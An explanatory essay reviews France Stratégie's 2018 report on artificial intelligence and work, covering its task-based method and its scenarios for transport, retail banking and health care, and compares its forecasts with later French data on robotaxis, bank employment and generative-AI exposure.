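# France Stratégie's 2018 report on artificial intelligence and work

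## What the ministers asked and how the report answered

*Intelligence artificielle et travail* (2018), by Salima Benhamou and Lionel Janin, examines how artificial intelligence (AI) would change jobs and working conditions. Both worked at France Stratégie, a foresight and policy advisory body attached to the French Prime Minister. Muriel Pénicaud, then Minister of Labour, and Mounir Mahjoubi, then Secretary of State for Digital Affairs, had requested the report. The main question, as France Stratégie's head Gilles de Margerie put it in the foreword, was whether AI would transform work abruptly, with heavy effects on employment, or continue the digitisation of previous decades. Benhamou and Janin studied transport, retail banking and health. They expected continuity in most cases but did not rule out sudden upheaval in a few.

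### The commission and its evidence

France Stratégie's *Artificial Intelligence and Work* (2018), an English presentation file, dates the ministers' request to 9 October 2017 and the report's delivery to 29 March 2018. France Stratégie's web page of the same title (2018) is dated 28 March. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, which now houses France Stratégie's work, hosts that page.

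Janin did not start from nothing. A year earlier he had led a working group with Rand Hindi, a technology entrepreneur who sat on the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy. The group had two months to contribute to the AI strategy that the government presented on 21 March 2017. Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017), in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle*, expected AI to change the content of jobs far more than it would abolish them. They also drew up a checklist for judging whether a machine will take over a given task:

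- Is the technology advanced enough?
- Does the task call for narrow, specialised thinking or for a broad range of it?
- Would people accept its automation?
- Does it need emotional intelligence?
- Does it need complex manual work?

Only the first of these is purely about technical ability. The 2018 report applies the same way of thinking to actual sectors.

The Prime Minister had meanwhile asked Cédric Villani, a member of parliament, to lead a wider inquiry into research, industrial policy, uses of AI in public services, ethics and social acceptance. The two teams exchanged views but covered different subjects, which explains some gaps in the France Stratégie report. Benhamou and Janin say little about jobs in building AI, for instance, because Villani's inquiry covered the training and retention of specialists.

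Benhamou and Janin relied on published studies and on hearings with nearly 60 people. They ran no survey of workers or employers and built no model of employment. The annex names officials of five union confederations (CFDT, CGT, FO, CFTC and CFE-CGC), of Syntec Numérique, which represents digital companies, and of associations of hospitals, general practitioners and radiologists. Roughly a third of the names come from medicine, hospitals or health companies. The annex lists no haulage company or hauliers' federation, although Benhamou and Janin think the occupation of driver will probably disappear in the long run. Hearings are a good way to learn how people do a job and where a new tool would meet resistance, but a poor way to count jobs. The stated aim was only to illustrate plausible changes, without giving precise answers about the future of work.

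Benhamou and Janin chose transport, retail banking and health partly because commentators regularly named them as the most exposed sectors, and partly because they mix public and private employers and different kinds of regulation. These are instructive cases, but they do not represent the whole economy. Transport and storage, finance and insurance, and human health together made up about 15% of French value added in 2016. Administrative and accounting staff, who work in every sector, have no chapter of their own. The rapporteurs mention in their recommendations that AI could affect these staff strongly, but do not elaborate.

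### Why the analysis starts from tasks

Benhamou and Janin define AI by its use, as the technologies that aim to perform by computer cognitive tasks that humans have traditionally done. In practice they mean mostly machine learning, in which software learns a pattern from many examples, and especially the deep neural networks that had progressed rapidly since about 2010. They have in mind software that recognises images and speech, translates simple texts, holds short conversations or uses sensor data to predict breakdowns. They exclude factory robots, which spread before these advances, and "strong" AI with a human grasp of context and common sense, which they consider out of reach.

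According to the report, machines could now take on a new type of task. Engines had already taken over physical force, and computers had taken over calculation by fixed rules. Machine learning added the classification of images, sounds and texts, provided that the task was regular enough or that plenty of examples existed. Because an occupation includes some tasks that fit this description and others that don't, the rapporteurs had to examine the individual tasks within it.

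Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that technology could automate up to 47% of jobs in the United States, the most famous figure in the debate. Benhamou and Janin thought the figure was so high partly because the study analysed occupations. Researchers who analysed tasks had found that 10 to 15% of jobs could be automated. Hindi and colleagues had already tried to reconcile the two results by suggesting that about a tenth of jobs are automatable, while nearly half of tasks are open to change.

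An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the unit of analysis. A removals company employs 100 claims clerks. Their job has ten tasks that take equal time on average: opening the file, checking the contract, sorting photographs of the damage, calculating depreciation, drafting a standard letter, recording the payment, calming angry customers, inspecting a broken piano, negotiating with the depot and deciding doubtful cases. Software can do the first six.

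An analyst who rates whole occupations may call this one automatable because software could do most of its work, and so count all 100 jobs as at risk. Another analyst looks at what each clerk does and counts only the jobs in which software could do the tasks that fill at least 70% of the clerk's time. Only the 12 clerks who work at head office and never see a customer pass that threshold, so the second analyst counts 12% of the jobs as at risk instead of 100%.

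Neither figure is a forecast of employment. If the number of claims stays the same and the company can reorganize the remaining work, 40 clerks can do what 100 did, and 60 jobs are lost even though the occupation survives. If cheaper handling brings in two and a half times as many claims, all 100 clerks keep their jobs. The task-based estimates are a sound correction to the 47%, but they are less reassuring than they look, because an occupation can lose many jobs without disappearing. Benhamou and Janin warn that all these studies measure only potential job destruction and leave out new jobs and the other forces that shape work.

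To judge the net effect on jobs, the report looked at history and found no case of technical progress causing massive net job losses. It cites the German car industry, among the most robotised in the world, which employed more than 800,000 people in 2016, up 100,000 from twenty years earlier. The French industry employed 440,000. The comparison is weaker than it seems because a heavily automated industry may add jobs by winning customers from its rivals, so the German gains could partly be losses elsewhere. Unédic's *Emploi et IA générative* (2025), a review from the body that manages French unemployment insurance, gives a more mixed history. It says earlier technological revolutions had fairly positive results overall, but many people lost their jobs as occupations disappeared, and the new occupations required different skills.

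### What newer French estimates measure

Recent French figures differ even more widely than the old ones, mainly because they measure different things. Exposure is the share of jobs containing tasks that AI could do or speed up. Substitution is narrower and covers only those tasks in which AI would replace the worker. Observed job loss is a fall in actual employment that a researcher can trace to AI.

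*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), explains how economists calculate exposure to AI. They score each task for how far AI could automate it or greatly speed it up at acceptable quality, then combine the scores for each occupation, weighting tasks by importance. The scores may come from experts, patents or AI systems themselves. Published estimates of the share of jobs exposed range from 5% to 60%, mainly because studies define exposure differently. Some count every job that AI touches, and others only those in which it could do a significant share of the work.

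The latest French count, by economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, uses the broad sense of the word. It puts about 4.5 million employees in the group most exposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound on request. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that women hold nearly 63% of these jobs, against 49.5% of all employee jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first in the ranking. The three-sector method of 2018 largely left these workers out.

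A job's exposure to AI does not show whether AI will replace the worker. Chopard and colleagues cite experiments in which AI raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14% and of software developers by 26%. If AI takes over the less valuable tasks and leaves judgement and dealings with people to the worker, each worker produces more for the same wage, and employers may want more of them. Employers will want fewer workers if AI can do everything they were paying for. The outcome also depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, as with the removals company.

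Chopard and colleagues find no clear effect of AI on total employment in the research so far. Of five recent studies in their overview, three found no effect, one covering Europe found none or a slightly positive one, and one on the United Kingdom found a negative one. Most such studies compare more and less exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The results can depend on how exposure is measured. When two economists repeated one comparison with five measures of exposure, only two gave a statistically significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers, of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

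Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, that since the end of 2022 young people's hires on permanent contracts had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. In press reports on the central bank's figures, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring in office occupations at 28%. Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations had fallen too, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

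Insee (2026), the national statistics institute, describes a sharper change in computer programming, where employment fell over two years while value added rose. The decline appears to be concentrated among young entrants. Because output was rising, a simple slump in demand is a less likely explanation, but firms may have been correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. Comparing occupations controls for shocks that affect all of them equally, but not for a shock specific to office and software work. The evidence for an effect on young recruits is therefore fairly strong, but there is still no evidence of a fall in total French employment.

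### Two scenarios for the speed of change

Benhamou and Janin had no such data and worked with two scenarios. In the gradual scenario, employers bring in AI as part of a digitisation already under way. Tasks, skills and organisations change step by step, and there is time to retrain people. In the disruption scenario, new firms, French or foreign, exploit the possibilities first, and existing employers have very little time to adapt. The rapporteurs thought the revival of AI was too recent to provide an example of disruption, so they used the older example of smartphones with satellite navigation, which let booking platforms disrupt the taxi trade.

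The two scenarios are deliberately extreme, "even caricatures", as the rapporteurs put it. They expected real sectors to fall between the two, and activities within a sector to develop differently from one another. Both scenarios assume much the same technology. Benhamou and Janin held that the breakthrough had already come, around 2010, and that the remaining uncertainty was how fast it would spread through France.

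The speed at which AI spreads depends on several factors: the data available, the cost and likely return, regulation, acceptance by customers and workers, the skills available and the state of the workforce. These factors can have opposing effects. A shortage of workers gives employers a reason to automate, while outdated regulation may hold them back or give a newcomer an opening. The rapporteurs thought disruption required several conditions at once: a new service made possible by AI, strong demand for it, obsolete regulation, and foreign competition or new entrants. For that reason, they found a radical and massive transformation of work across the economy hardly credible. Yet they also wrote that any sector could face disruption, and their main advice to everyone concerned was to "be ready".

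Later surveys support the emphasis on conditions other than technical ability. French companies can buy much the same AI as their neighbours, but *Entreprises françaises* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026), which uses surveys from twelve euro-area countries, found that French companies report markedly lower adoption. Company size and the mix of sectors do not explain the gap. French firms cite a lack of AI skills less often than firms in the other countries, and cite worries about data, privacy and ethics more often. Even so, a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

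Benhamou and Janin distinguish three ways in which AI changes tasks, a classification they took from a consultancy's study of banking jobs. AI can make a task possible that was too tedious or expensive before, such as checking huge numbers of transactions for anomalies. It can automate a task that people already do, often leaving them to supervise the machine. Or it can assist a decision, as when a doctor consults diagnostic software but still makes the decision. Automation may take work away from existing workers, unlike newly possible tasks. The same tool can have both effects. For example, a chatbot adds a service when it answers customers at midnight, but replaces employees' work when it answers them during office hours.

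Automation also changes the tasks that remain. If software handles the easy cases, workers face one difficult case after another. This may raise their skills but also increase the strain on them, which the rapporteurs called work intensification. They thought better working conditions were just as plausible, depending on how employers organise the work and who benefits from higher productivity.

### The five-year horizon

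The report's main limitation is the scope Benhamou and Janin chose. They covered only AI that already existed or would fairly certainly be available soon, and looked about five years ahead, or ten for autonomous vehicles. They left open the possibility of radical technical advances.

In 2018 there was a good case for not basing the report's advice on predicted breakthroughs. Each machine learning system did one kind of task, usually after training on a large set of examples made for it, and nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. The rapporteurs quote Yann LeCun, a leading researcher in the field, who said that truly intelligent machines would require solving unsupervised learning (learning without human-labelled examples), which might take years or decades. Ministers needed advice on training and regulation that did not depend on guessing when that would happen. Another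 prediction of mass unemployment would also have added little to a public debate already full of them.

The drawback of the choice became clear when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before the five years from March 2018 were up. Large language models of the type behind it learn mainly from unlabelled text, so the advance came in the area LeCun had named. They also loosened two of the constraints on which the gradual scenario rested. In 2018 a bank that wanted a chatbot had to train it on suitable conversations. A general-purpose model can draft, summarise, translate and write code from a plain instruction, so a lack of in-house data is less of an obstacle. Chopard and colleagues also point out that mass availability and a simple conversational interface speed up adoption.

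Agents go further because they carry out a series of tasks on their own. Benhamou and Janin had named the interdependence of tasks as a factor to weigh before calling a job automatable. At the removals company, a person still had to carry each claim from one step to the next, even if software could do six of the steps. An agent can open the file, check the contract, assess the photographs and send the letter without anyone moving the claim between steps. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing on AI and employment argued that the prospect of such systems makes a labour market shock more credible, although only a third of American companies had so far run even an exploratory project with them.

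The determinants of diffusion still matter when technology advances faster. Chopard and colleagues expect productivity gains to spread gradually, because firms have to reorganise, retrain staff and invest further before they benefit from AI. But they add that AI agents and autonomous robots could substantially change the employment effects they describe. The 2018 scenarios vary how quickly employers adopt a more or less fixed technology, whereas since 2022 the technology has been changing while employers adopt it.

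## Transport: lorry drivers, taxis and trains

Benhamou and Janin limited their transport chapter to road and rail, the two areas they expected self-driving vehicles to affect. About 800,000 people in France worked as drivers, and the rapporteurs thought self-driving vehicles could radically change the job. How much of the work would disappear depended on how long a vehicle could run without human supervision.

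### Why the rapporteurs chose level 4

Engineers describe driving automation with six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. Benhamou and Janin used this scale, and *Le véhicule connecté et automatisé* (2025), by the French carmakers' committee (CCFA), still uses it.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Drives and watches the road |
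| 2 | Handles steering and speed together, for example to change lanes on a motorway | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives alone in defined settings, such as motorways | Nothing, within those settings |
| 5 | Drives alone anywhere | Nothing |

Most cars in 2018 were at level 1 and a few, including Teslas, at level 2. Tesla's latest software, FSD, is still assisted driving, so approving it in Europe would not replace any paid drivers. France authorised road tests of FSD on 2 September 2026 (Molle, *France tests Tesla self-driving two months after calling it too risky*, 2026). France now intends to support the software in a European vote on 15 December, according to *Tesla FSD en Europe* (Baut, 2026).

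Benhamou and Janin expected level 3 to be temporary. Experiments had shown that a person who is not driving may need about 30 seconds to react properly when a situation is beyond the machine's capabilities. A lorry at 90 km/h covers 750 metres in that time, so at level 3 an employer still has to keep an alert driver in the cab. Level 4 is the first level at which the driver can sleep or stay at home. Manufacturers and some studies forecast it for around 2025, and no manufacturer had announced level 5, so the rapporteurs analysed level 4 over a ten-year horizon.

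### Lorries: from convoys to local drivers

Road haulage had strong reasons to automate. Roads carried 90% of French freight, hauliers faced competitors from other European countries, and labour made up 35 to 45% of their costs in Europe. Motorways are also the easiest roads for a machine. Benhamou and Janin described the change in stages:

1. Lorries form convoys on the motorway, linked electronically so that they can save fuel and drive more safely. Each still has a driver, who can rest while the convoy drives itself.
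2. Regulators change the rules on rest so that lorries can run for longer.
3. Only the lead lorry carries a driver, who also handles jobs such as refuelling.
4. Local drivers take lorries to a transfer area beside the motorway, and others collect them at the far end. Controllers supervise the fleet remotely.

The second stage matters because European rules limit a driver to four and a half hours at the wheel without a break, and normally to nine hours a day. A lorry averaging 80 km/h needs twelve and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, roughly the distance from Lille to Marseille, so one driver cannot legally make the trip in a day. That would become possible if ten of those hours were spent in an automated convoy and no longer counted as driving.

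In the last stage, demand moves from long-distance drivers to local ones, who have shorter routes and better working conditions. The rapporteurs expected this to reorganise the industry, since 84% of its nearly 35,000 companies had fewer than ten employees. But those small companies employed only a fifth of the industry's 338,000 workers. Over half worked for companies with 20 to 249 staff, which are better placed to pay for transfer yards and control rooms.

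Hauliers were also short of long-distance drivers. Job offers had risen by 25.6%, while the number of new jobseekers had risen by 10.2%, and the rapporteurs expected an ageing workforce to make the shortage worse. The shortage could considerably soften the effect of automation, because a driverless lorry that fills a vacancy or replaces a retiring driver puts nobody out of work. This helps only if driverless lorries are introduced no faster than drivers leave.

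### Would cheaper haulage save the jobs?

Benhamou and Janin thought that automation would probably reduce employment for long-distance drivers, but that it would also lower costs and so increase the use of road haulage. Enough extra traffic could make up for the lost jobs.

Suppose automation halves the driver time needed for each delivery. With labour at 35 to 45% of costs, the cost of a delivery falls by 17.5 to 22.5%. Suppose too that hauliers pass the whole saving on to customers and that the technology is free. Traffic must then double to keep total driver hours constant. Economists measure the response of demand to price as an elasticity: at −1, a 1% price cut raises demand by about 1%. If *s* is labour's share of costs and the elasticity *e* is constant, the condition is:

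(1 − *s*/2)^*e* = 2

For traffic to double, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about −3.6 if labour is 35% of costs, or −2.7 if it is 45%. Daniel Graham and Stephen Glaister reviewed published estimates for road freight in 2004 and found an average of about −1, with a wide spread. At −1, traffic grows by 21 to 29% and driver hours still fall by 35 to 39%. Hauliers would have to halve their prices to double traffic at that elasticity, which they could not do even if they saved the entire wage bill, because wages are only 35 to 45% of their costs.

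Sensors and computers would add to the cost of lorries, so prices would probably fall by less than in the illustration, though fuel savings and longer running hours would help lower them. But even if all French rail freight moved to the road, road traffic would grow by only about a ninth, so cheaper haulage would save some jobs but far from all of them.

### Taxis and public transport

The rapporteurs took the disruption scenario seriously for taxis and haulage. Fleets of self-driving taxis directly threatened the jobs of tens of thousands of drivers, and General Motors was aiming to launch one in 2019. Some studies estimated that automated driving in dense cities was more than ten years away, but a city could force a fairly abrupt change by closing its centre to everything except automated shuttles. Companies would probably prove self-driving lorries abroad first, on long, straight roads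 such as those through the Arizona desert. European regulators would then find it hard to refuse the technology, and might even compete to approve it. If automation came in stages, starting on motorways, haulage could still follow the gradual scenario.

Benhamou and Janin expected public transport to change gradually. Their best evidence was the metro. Lille's metro and line 14 in Paris had been automatic from the start, so no driver lost a post there. Converting an existing line took about ten years of planning, long enough for some drivers to retire and others to retrain, for example as line supervisors. In the Paris region, automation also responded to public demand for more frequent and regular trains. The operator RATP has since converted line 4 in the same way, finishing around the start of 2024.

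The metro is a good guide to what a large public employer with a local monopoly can do, but not to haulage, where a company with five lorries has no control room to move its drivers into. Even a railway monopoly does not fully protect an operator from competition. The rapporteurs noted that on some routes the national railway, SNCF, had found that its main competitors were long-distance coaches and the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar.

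Benhamou and Janin expected public transport jobs to split three ways as automated vehicles spread from new services to existing bus, tram, metro and train lines. Some workers would move up to supervising vehicles, others to passenger service, and the remaining jobs would disappear. They gave no numbers for the three groups. Remote supervision saves labour only if each supervisor watches several vehicles, so it can employ only a minority of drivers unless services expand a lot. Passenger service may offer more posts, because people may want staff on board at night or in quiet places even when nobody has to drive.

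The rapporteurs did not expect small automated vehicles to replace buses and trains on busy routes, because they would congest the roads. Figures from Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, support this view. In *Reprendre la main sur le véhicule autonome*, Matagne (2026) calculates that Waymo's cars carry 0.73 people on average, largely because about 44% of their trips are empty. Matagne founded a ride-sharing company and argues for shared vehicles, but the congestion problem exists regardless of his preference.

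### Mechanics who follow instructions

AI could change maintenance even without self-driving vehicles. Sensors already measured wear on trains, lorries and equipment, and machine learning could use their data to predict faults. Workshops would then service parts only when necessary, and vehicles would spend less time out of use.

Benhamou and Janin worried about how software that predicts breakdowns would affect mechanics' skills. The software would identify both the faulty part and the repair, as if a doctor were given the diagnosis and the treatment together. Mechanics could hardly dispute the prediction, because the breakdown would not have happened yet. The work could split between a few experts, who step in when the software fails, and others who follow its instructions without understanding the whole vehicle.

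The rapporteurs thought the risk was limited in heavy-vehicle workshops, where employers wanted every employee to be able to make a full diagnosis, and greater in neighbourhood garages. Garages faced a commercial threat as well, since manufacturers could use the complexity of new vehicles to sell maintenance along with them. Better forecasts would also smooth out peaks in the workload, but the rapporteurs feared that more regimented and routine days would make the trade less attractive when it was already short of experienced people in their thirties.

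### What happened to the forecasts

General Motors did not have its robotaxi fleet in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise later launched a service in San Francisco before Waymo, but failed after GM had invested more than $10 billion in it, according to Voyages d'Affaires' *Robotaxis*. GM returned to autonomous vehicles in early 2026, but only for assisted driving and business uses in controlled environments.

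The rapporteurs also mentioned Japan's plan for a large automated transport service at the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. The Games took place a year late, and Toyota ran shuttles inside the athletes' village with operators on board. It suspended them for several days after one hit a visually impaired Paralympic athlete. The French company Navya had about 50 shuttles on routes of up to two kilometres. Matagne writes that Navya and EasyMile, another French company, ended up in receivership or sold off in pieces.

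The forecast that level 4 would arrive around 2025 was much more accurate, though not for France. Matagne dates the technology's arrival to mid-2024. In May of that year, France Stratégie (2024) counted 16 commercial robotaxi fleets operating in cities without a safety operator on board: 12 in China, four in the United States and none in Europe. AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American and Chinese fleets more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. Waymo was providing over 450,000 rides a week by December 2025, according to a leaked figure that Matagne quotes.

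Robotaxis are only starting to appear in Europe. A trial of about ten vehicles that began in Zagreb in April 2026 is the continent's first, according to AFP. Bolt has just begun tests in Luxembourg (Cimino, *Les premiers robotaxis de Bolt circulent en Europe*, 2026), and Waymo plans to carry its first passengers in Madrid in 2027 (San Vicente, *Après l'Allemagne, Waymo annonce des taxis autonomes à Madrid*, 2026).

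In France, the automated vehicles now carrying passengers are mostly small shuttles, much as Benhamou and Janin expected. Ficca's *Renault fait rouler ses premiers minibus autonomes électriques en France* (2026) reports that two automated minibuses opened to passengers in Châteauroux on 2 December 2026 as part of the town's public transport network. According to Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026), two more have run on the A10 motorway south of Paris since March and covered 40,000 km in six months. Benhamou and Janin had predicted motorway services of this kind.

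### Why France is behind

The law is not the main reason. On 29 March 2018, the day Benhamou and Janin delivered their report, President Emmanuel Macron promised rules by 2022 that would allow autonomous vehicles on the roads, in a speech quoted at the start of *Développement des véhicules autonomes* (2018). Idrac (2025) explains in *Mobilités routières automatisées et connectées* that France adopted a framework in 2021, completed it for passengers in 2022 and extended it to freight by decree in 2024. The framework, together with a 2022 EU regulation on vehicle approval, allows fully automated vehicles to operate as part of a transport system whose safety the operator has demonstrated.

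Operators lack an approved vehicle to put into such a system. RATP's head of innovation complained about this at a government conference in October 2026, according to *Véhicule autonome* (Kapela, 2026). France has held 200 trials in eight years, but companies want commercial approval rather than just permission to experiment. The government has promised a national approval framework by mid-2027.

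Benhamou and Janin doubted that protective rules in one member state could delay the autonomous vehicle once it worked. They expected approval in one country to extend in practice to the whole EU. Yet in June 2026 European ministers were still preparing a scheme that would free companies from having to seek approval for trials in each country, AFP reported. Benhamou and Janin were right that regulation would affect the pace, but they overestimated how quickly the single market would remove national barriers.

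Driverless lorries have made less progress than driverless taxis. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer. Its lorries travel individually rather than in convoys. Daimler, a leading lorry maker, gave up on convoys in 2019 because they saved less fuel than it had hoped. Haulage may therefore skip the stage in which a driver leads a convoy, which would give drivers less time to adapt than Benhamou and Janin expected.

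Too few automated vehicles operate in France to have had a measurable effect on the number of drivers yet. In 2024 the International Road Transport Union, which represents hauliers and has an interest in the subject, still reported a shortage of lorry drivers, with hundreds of thousands of unfilled jobs across Europe.

The first sizeable French fleets of automated vehicles should appear in the Paris region. The taxi company G7 and its partner Milla plan to run ten in Clichy in 2028 and hope for 100 by 2030. The regional transport authority wants more than 100 shared shuttles by 2030 but no robotaxis (Kapela, *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome*, 2026). Stellantis, Bolt and the Chinese company Pony.ai intend to start in five towns in 2028 (Kapela, *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028*, 2026). If the first two projects meet their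 targets, they will put only about 200 vehicles on the road by 2030.

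## Retail banking and health care

Benhamou and Janin thought gradual change was more likely than disruption in both retail banking and health care, partly because of regulation. A company with better software cannot take deposits or treat patients without permission from the authorities, whereas booking platforms had entered the taxi trade with little more than a smartphone app.

### Bank advisers and retirements

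The 195 banks that belonged to the Association française des banques (AFB), an employers' body, employed 198,000 people in 2016. Around half dealt with customers, and just over a quarter processed transactions. About 35,000 were personal advisers, who arrange loans and sell savings products to individuals.

The rapporteurs expected AI to change the bank adviser's job profoundly. Software would keep track of tax and banking rules, speed up credit applications and flag possible fraud, and chatbots would answer simple questions. Advisers could then spend more time recommending investments and loans, and would need social skills more than technical knowledge. But a bank could train its call-centre agents, helped by the same software, to do part of the adviser's work. It might also sell a cheap service with only automated help and charge extra for talking to a person.

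The rapporteurs wrote in the full text that such tools could reduce the number of customer service staff. France Stratégie's English presentation states more firmly that the tools "will lead to a decrease in numbers of employees".

As in road haulage, the rapporteurs counted on retirements to help absorb the change. Employment at AFB banks had been falling since 2012 as a large generation of staff left, but they expected these departures to peak in 2017 and 2018 and to have a major effect only until 2020. Banking chatbots were still at an early stage, so retirements would help most before AI had much effect.

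According to the report, disruption of retail banking required a new service good enough to make customers switch in large numbers, existing banks that failed to see it coming, and weak regulatory barriers, all at the same time. The report found little sign of this. Many financial start-ups hoped that a bank would buy them, as BNP Paribas had bought Nickel. The new online banks often belonged to a traditional bank or had no banking licence, in which case they could handle payments but not lend.

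### Orange Bank's chatbot

Orange Bank, which the telecoms operator Orange launched in November 2017, looked like a possible exception. Its customers' first contact was Djingo, a chatbot that ran on IBM's Watson AI software. The bank had nearly 100,000 customers by March 2018, according to TelecomTV's *Orange Bank brings unique customer experience with its virtual advisor* (2018). The Paypers' *Orange Bank selects IBM Watson for virtual advisor tech* (2018) reports almost 24,000 conversations a week, nearly a fifth of them outside working hours.

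Orange Bank told the rapporteurs that its software understood about 80% of requests, yet agents still had to handle about half of all requests. If agents received all 20 in every 100 requests that the software failed to understand, they also received about 30 that it had understood. For example, a chatbot may understand that a customer has transferred money to the wrong account but be unable to get it back. A manager who planned staffing from the 80% figure would have expected agents to handle about 20 requests in every 100 instead of about 50.

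The requests that reach agents are also harder than average. Suppose a bank receives 70 simple requests and 30 complex ones, and software settles 50 of the simple ones. Suppose also that an agent needs four minutes for a simple request and twelve for a complex one.

| What agents handle | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple requests | 70 | 20 |
| Complex requests | 30 | 30 |
| Share that is complex | 30% | 60% |
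| Total time | 640 minutes | 440 minutes |
| Average time per request | 6.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

The number of requests halves, but the work falls by only 31%. If the bank also halves its staff, the remaining agents have 37.5% more work than they have time for. Even if it cuts staff by just 31%, the remaining agents lose the easy requests that used to give them a break. Bank representatives who spoke to the rapporteurs worried about this intensification of work. They also feared isolation, because an employee who gets every answer from an application has less reason to ask a colleague.

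Crédit Mutuel, a mutual bank, used the same IBM technology for its advisers. *The introduction of cognitive technology at Crédit Mutuel* (Rublé, 2018) describes an e-mail analyser and two virtual assistants, the first results of a project that began in mid-2015. Software that helps an adviser reply changes the mix of requests less than a chatbot that answers customers directly.

Orange Bank never made an annual profit. In June 2023, when the bank had over two million customers, Orange announced that it would gradually withdraw it from the French and Spanish markets. Under an agreement of February 2024, Orange referred its French customers to Hello bank!, BNP Paribas's online bank. According to the French banking supervisor (ACPR, 2025), the decision to withdraw Orange Bank's licence was made on 17 June 2025. The bank's failure fits the rapporteurs' view that newcomers would struggle to displace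 established banks, but it is poor evidence about chatbots, since a bank can lose money for many other reasons.

Revolut, a London company, has done better, announcing in May 2025 that it had more than five million customers in France and would apply for a French banking licence. It already held a Lithuanian licence, which is valid across the EU, so the regulatory barrier was lower than the rapporteurs had suggested. But Revolut won its customers mainly with cheap payments and a convenient app, and AI played little part.

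### Bank jobs since 2018

AFB banks employed 186,200 people at the end of 2025, according to the French Banking Federation's *Chiffres clés et évolution de l’emploi dans le secteur bancaire en 2025* (2026). That is 6% below the 2016 figure, but the two may not be comparable, because the 2025 figure includes 10,000 people on work-study contracts and the list of member banks changes over time.

The annual rates of change are a better guide. Employment shrank by an average of 1.5% a year from 2017 to 2022 and by 1.3% a year from 2023 to 2025, which implies a fall of about 12% in nine years. On average, the decline has not accelerated since ChatGPT came out, though it did speed up from 0.6% in 2023 to 1.7% in each of the next two years.

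The federation's members, a wider group than the AFB, had 368,800 employees in total at the end of 2025. Excluding work-study contracts, their workforce has shrunk by an average of 0.76% a year since 2018, compared with 3.22% for banks across the EU. FBF's *Employment in banking* (2026) calls this a "controlled reduction".

Banks have reduced staff largely by hiring less. They recruited 49,000 people in 2022 and 34,400 in 2025. At AFB banks, back-office jobs fell from 6.2% of permanent hires in 2022 to 2.6% in 2025, while IT jobs reached 15.9%. Customer-facing jobs still accounted for more than half. Older forms of automation also reduce back-office work, so AI may explain only part of the change.

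Retirement now accounts for one departure in five at AFB banks, so it can no longer absorb much change alone. Departures across the sector fell by 11% in 2025, so banks can cut fewer jobs without dismissing people. Bergeaud and colleagues found the same in exposed occupations generally. However, the under-30s make up a growing share of recruits to permanent posts at AFB banks, and took nearly half of those posts in 2025.

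French banks are still investing heavily in AI. Crédit Agricole SA, the listed part of the Crédit Agricole group, plans to spend €500 million on it over three years, according to MoneyVox's *Le Crédit Agricole va investir 500 millions d'euros pour intégrer l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The group has since signed a partnership with the French AI company Mistral, according to ABC Bourse's *Crédit Agricole s'allie à Mistral pour accélérer le déploiement de l'IA* (2026).

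In October 2026, the British bank Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs by the end of the year as it adopts AI, according to MoneyVox's *La banque Barclays annonce supprimer environ 5 000 emplois grâce à l'IA* (2026). The cuts equal 5% of its staff, about three times the recent annual rate of decline at AFB banks. A company that wants to cut costs has its own reasons to attribute job cuts to technology, so the announcement is weak evidence of the effect of AI alone.

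Disruption may still come from outside banking. George (2026), in *L’IA générative s’interpose de plus en plus*, reports that customers increasingly use generative AI in their financial decisions, and that AI agents could become competitors if banks do not quickly build agents into their services. An agent can compare accounts and recommend a loan without taking deposits or lending money itself, so regulation protects banks less from this kind of competitor than from a new bank.

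### What the rapporteurs expected in health care

Watson, the software behind Djingo, was also the best-known product in medical AI. Benhamou and Janin found that French hospitals used AI very little in 2018, but expected it to move tasks between professions in a sector with almost 1.9 million health professionals.

Radiologists would leave routine images to software and concentrate on complex cases. They would also do more interventional radiology, in which a doctor uses imaging to guide a biopsy or a treatment. Radiographers, who take the images, might make first-level diagnoses with the software's help if the law allowed it. The French federation of radiologists told the rapporteurs that the profession was already preparing for more interventional work.

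In cardiology, software would read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. General practitioners and emergency doctors, and perhaps nurses and firefighters, could then use the test more often, and France's 7,000 cardiologists would see fewer simple cases. Software also made it practical to analyse recordings lasting several days, which doctors had rarely done because it took too long.

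Connected devices would measure weight and blood pressure remotely, giving nurses time to analyse the data and prepare treatment options for the doctor. The rapporteurs thought machines would probably take over all routine analyses in medical laboratories within five years. They expected some workers to gain skills and others to lose them. A radiographer who makes diagnoses with software becomes more qualified, while a specialist may lose complicated tasks to the software.

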